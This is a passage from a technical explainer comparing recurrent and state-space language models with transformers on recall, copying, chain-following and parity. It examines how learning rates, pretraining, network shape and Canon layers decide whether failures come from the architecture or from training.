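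A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on tracking a variable with five possible values. On each such token, a network that can only guess has a loss of about 2.3 bits, while one that tracks the variable perfectly has a loss of almost zero. Averaged over all tokens, the two losses differ by about 0.00023 bits per token. At about four bytes per token, that is 0.00006 bits per byte, about a fiftieth of the difference above.

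Recall can be just as hard to judge from average perplexity. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models* Part 4.2, trained 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, all the linear recurrent networks predicted Wikipedia text better than the standard transformer, with perplexities of 9.20 to 9.47 against 9.60. Allen-Zhu then gave the models five statements of the form "[name] was born in the year of [year]", separated by unrelated text, and asked for the first person's birth year.

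With no unrelated text, every model was at least 99% accurate. With 500 tokens of it, the recurrent networks with 8 billion parameters scored between 94.9% and 98.2%, and the transformers scored at least 99.5%. With 2,000 tokens, the best recurrent network of that size scored 68.2%, while both transformers stayed above 97%.

Five names and years are far too little to fill a recurrent network's state, which has about a million numbers per layer in the largest models. Allen-Zhu therefore suspects that the networks are slow to learn the task. Because the question comes last, a recurrent network has to learn to keep all five facts while it reads everything else, whereas a transformer keeps every token automatically. Much longer training or better data might close the gap.

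The results at different sizes only partly support this explanation. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, one GDN model improved from 47.9% at 1.3 billion parameters to 54.9% at 3 billion and 68.2% at 8 billion. At the same sizes, a model with gated linear attention, a simpler recurrent design, rose from 48.3% to 71.4% and then fell to 66.6%. The largest recurrent models were trained on shorter texts than the others (4,096 tokens, against 12,288 at 3 billion parameters), which may have offset some of the benefit of size.

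### The learning rate can decide the result

The strongest evidence that training causes some recall failures comes from varying the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto trained more than 3,000 small networks to recall values paired with keys. Two-layer transformers succeeded across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most of those rates but almost perfectly within a narrow range.

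An experiment that tries only a few learning rates can miss that window. In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues missed it in some cases, so Mamba appeared unable to recall items from sequences much longer than the network was wide. The same architecture succeeded with a finer search over learning rates, so the earlier failure was due to training.

Okpekpe and Orvieto found the same sensitivity in copying, the task on which Mamba had done so badly against transformers. The shape of the network also mattered:

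| Network | Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Total state size does not explain the last row. The state of each Mamba layer grows with its width, but the 24-layer network has about 45% more state in total than the wide one and still fails. A comparison at equal parameters can therefore give opposite results, depending on whether the researcher makes Mamba deeper or wider.

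One failure in the same experiments does look architectural. A transformer with one layer couldn't learn the recall task at any width or learning rate tested. It needed a way to link each value to the key before it. When Okpekpe and Orvieto provided one by adding a short convolution to the keys, accuracy rose from 2% to 99%. Adding the convolution to the queries instead left accuracy at 2%, so the gain probably didn't come from making training easier in general.

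Mamba's narrow window may itself have an architectural cause. If a layer multiplies its state by 0.9 at every token, a token's influence shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps. The training signal for that token shrinks by the same factor. DeltaNet has no such decay, and it trained about as reliably as a transformer. Okpeke and Orvieto think this decay is the main reason for Mamba's narrow window, but they did not test it separately.

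These results cast some doubt on other comparisons that tried few settings. Merrill and colleagues used only three learning rates for the Olmo Hybrid recall test, in which GDN failed to recall 128 bits. On the test that combined recall with swaps, every architecture failed at the highest rate, so they dropped that rate. If GDN is as stable as DeltaNet, a finer search of learning rates might not help, but nobody has reported one for that test.

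*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* uses a network's dimensions to predict the maximum number of facts it can recall, and pretrained Mamba-2 models follow the same general trends. A network may fail well below that maximum because of poor training, but better training can't raise the maximum.

### Pretraining on the test's own data

Training from scratch can also put transformers at a disadvantage. SSMs first attracted wide attention through the six tests of Long Range Arena, on which S4 did far better than transformers. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, repeated the comparison but trained each network to fill in hidden tokens in the training inputs before training it to give answers. This extra stage used no additional data.

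| Network | From scratch, average | With pretraining, average | ListOps from scratch | ListOps with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.28 | 86.21 | 47.90 | 61.49 |
| S4 | 86.09 | 86.75 | 59.60 | 61.25 |

Pretraining cut the gap between S4's and the transformers' average scores from 11.8 points to 0.5, so nearly all of S4's advantage came from how researchers had trained the transformers. The extra computation wasn't the cause, since Amos and colleagues had trained the original networks until they stopped improving, and pretraining still helped when both methods used the same amount of computation.

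Pretraining improved results on ListOps even though the digits in its expressions are random, which means a network can rarely work out a hidden digit from the others. Pretraining therefore can't have helped much by teaching the network to predict digits. It may have taught the network to use information from distant positions, which would have given the later training a better starting point.

Pretraining helped S4 too, most of all on PathX-256, the longest test. In this test, the network must trace paths in an image that it reads as a sequence of 65,536 pixels. S4's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 87.1%. A researcher who had seen only the first score might have concluded that S4's state was too small to handle 65,536 tokens.

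These tests use training and test inputs of the same length, so they don't show whether pretraining would help a network apply a rule to longer inputs. Pretraining also isn't enough for every transformer. Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, to follow variables through code, but it still failed on arbitrary rearrangements.

### Canon layers and a test bed with unlimited data

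Pretraining on ordinary text may not give a network enough examples of a skill to learn it. *Physics of Language Models* Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) avoids this problem by taking one skill at a time and generating as much training data as the networks need. Its five tasks cover following chains of links, working through networks of dependencies, storing facts, doing arithmetic with memorised tables and parsing an artificial grammar.

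In the chain task, the network receives a shuffled list of links, such as B→E, A→D and D→B, and is asked which item comes a given number of steps after A. Three steps lead to E. The network must answer without writing the items in between. The training data include questions with every number of steps up to a maximum of 8 or 16. Including the easier questions matters because a network that trains only on one-step and three-step questions may learn the three-step ones late and unpredictably.

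In this test bed, Allen-Zhu found that a very small component could account for much of the difference between architectures. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector a weighted mix of that vector and the three before it:

$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i\odot h_{t-i} .$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$, one for each entry of the vector. Canon layers closely resemble the short convolution inside Mamba, but Allen-Zhu also placed them in other parts of the network. With Canon layers, gated linear attention could follow four links instead of one and overtook Mamba-2. Without its convolution, Mamba-2 fell to the level of plain gated linear attention. Much of Mamba-2's advantage therefore came from its convolution, not its SSM.

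Even with Canon layers in every architecture, transformers followed chains two to four times as long as the linear recurrent networks did. The recurrent networks stored about 40% more facts per parameter. A shortage of data can't explain the transformers' lead on chains, because every model had plentiful examples. Limited state size can't explain it either, because the recurrent networks' states were much larger than the task required. Allen-Zhu attributes the difference to small errors in storing and retrieving items, which add up over several steps.

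This is better evidence for an architectural cause than the Olmo Hybrid recall test, because it separates the skill from the amount of relevant data. But it shows only that recurrent networks learn long chains less readily, and they may still be able to express them.

The larger study, Part 4.2, tested whether the findings hold for language models trained on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu gave GDN and gated linear attention the same parameter count, state size and training data, and tried two or three learning rates for each. The table shows average accuracy on 13 tests of knowledge and common sense.

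| Network | 1.3B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 56.9 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| GDN | 58.0 | 63.7 | 68.0 |
| Gated linear attention with Canon layers | 59.7 | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| GDN with Canon layers | 59.4 | 64.2 | 68.2 |

GDN's lead disappears or nearly disappears once both networks have Canon layers. On these tests, its more complicated update seems to have helped mainly by mixing neighbouring tokens. The tests barely measure state tracking, so the update may still be useful for that. The version of GDN in this study also had no negative eigenvalues.

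Canon layers made little visible difference in earlier models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. At that scale, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data can move scores by 2 to 4 points. The benefit became clear only with at least ten times as much text, also of better quality. Two architectures with similar scores in a small experiment may therefore differ in ways that the experiment can't detect.

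Scores near chance are even less informative. Allen-Zhu also tested a two-step question. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and linked three more people to them, with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50%, and they lost most of this advantage when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. None of the smaller models had learned the task, so their similar scores don't show that their architectures are equally good at two-step reasoning.

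### Diagnosing one failure: Mamba-2 on parity

Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-2 did about as well as random guessing at determining whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. The following steps separate the possible causes of this result.

1. **Check that another network can learn from the same training.** Mamba-3 and GDN with negative eigenvalues both scored 100 on the test, so the examples were good enough to teach parity.

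2. **Compare the memory the task needs with the size of the state.** Parity requires one bit, so a full state can't be the cause. The same check also rules out a full state for the five birth years.

3. **Look for a proof, and note what it assumes.** Grazzi and colleagues proved that, at fixed precision, computing parity at every length requires a negative or complex multiplier, and Mamba-2 has only positive ones. For long enough strings, no amount of training would help. The proof doesn't set a length at which Mamba-2 must fail, so it doesn't by itself explain a failure on 256 bits.

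4. **Vary the training.** Lahoti and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of two widths and reported the best result. That makes a badly chosen learning rate less likely, though Okpekpe and Orvieto's results suggest that a finer search would be worthwhile. More training examples and several random starts would also help to rule out bad luck.

5. **Train on longer strings and find where accuracy collapses.** One could train separate networks on strings of up to 40, 80, 160 and 320 bits, and test each at several times its training length. If the architecture is the limit, a network may succeed at the lengths it trained on but should always fail at some greater length. This experiment would also show whether Mamba-2 can learn parity at its training lengths at all, since Lahoti and colleagues trained on up to 160 bits but reported scores only at 256.

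6. **Change only the part that the proof identifies.** Mamba-3 rotates its state by an angle that depends on the token. It failed without rotation, and also with an angle that depended only on position, so its other improvements can't explain its success. Chung and colleagues changed the original Mamba in a different way, by allowing negative multipliers, and it then tracked parity for 1,000 steps. Two different ways of giving the network a negative or complex multiplier that depends on the token both work, and the control versions without one fail.

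The last step is the strongest evidence that the architecture causes the failure. Training probably still contributes to the failure at 256 bits. A count of up to 256 fits in a 16-bit number, so Mamba-2 could in principle count the ones and check whether the total is odd, but this method is hard to learn.
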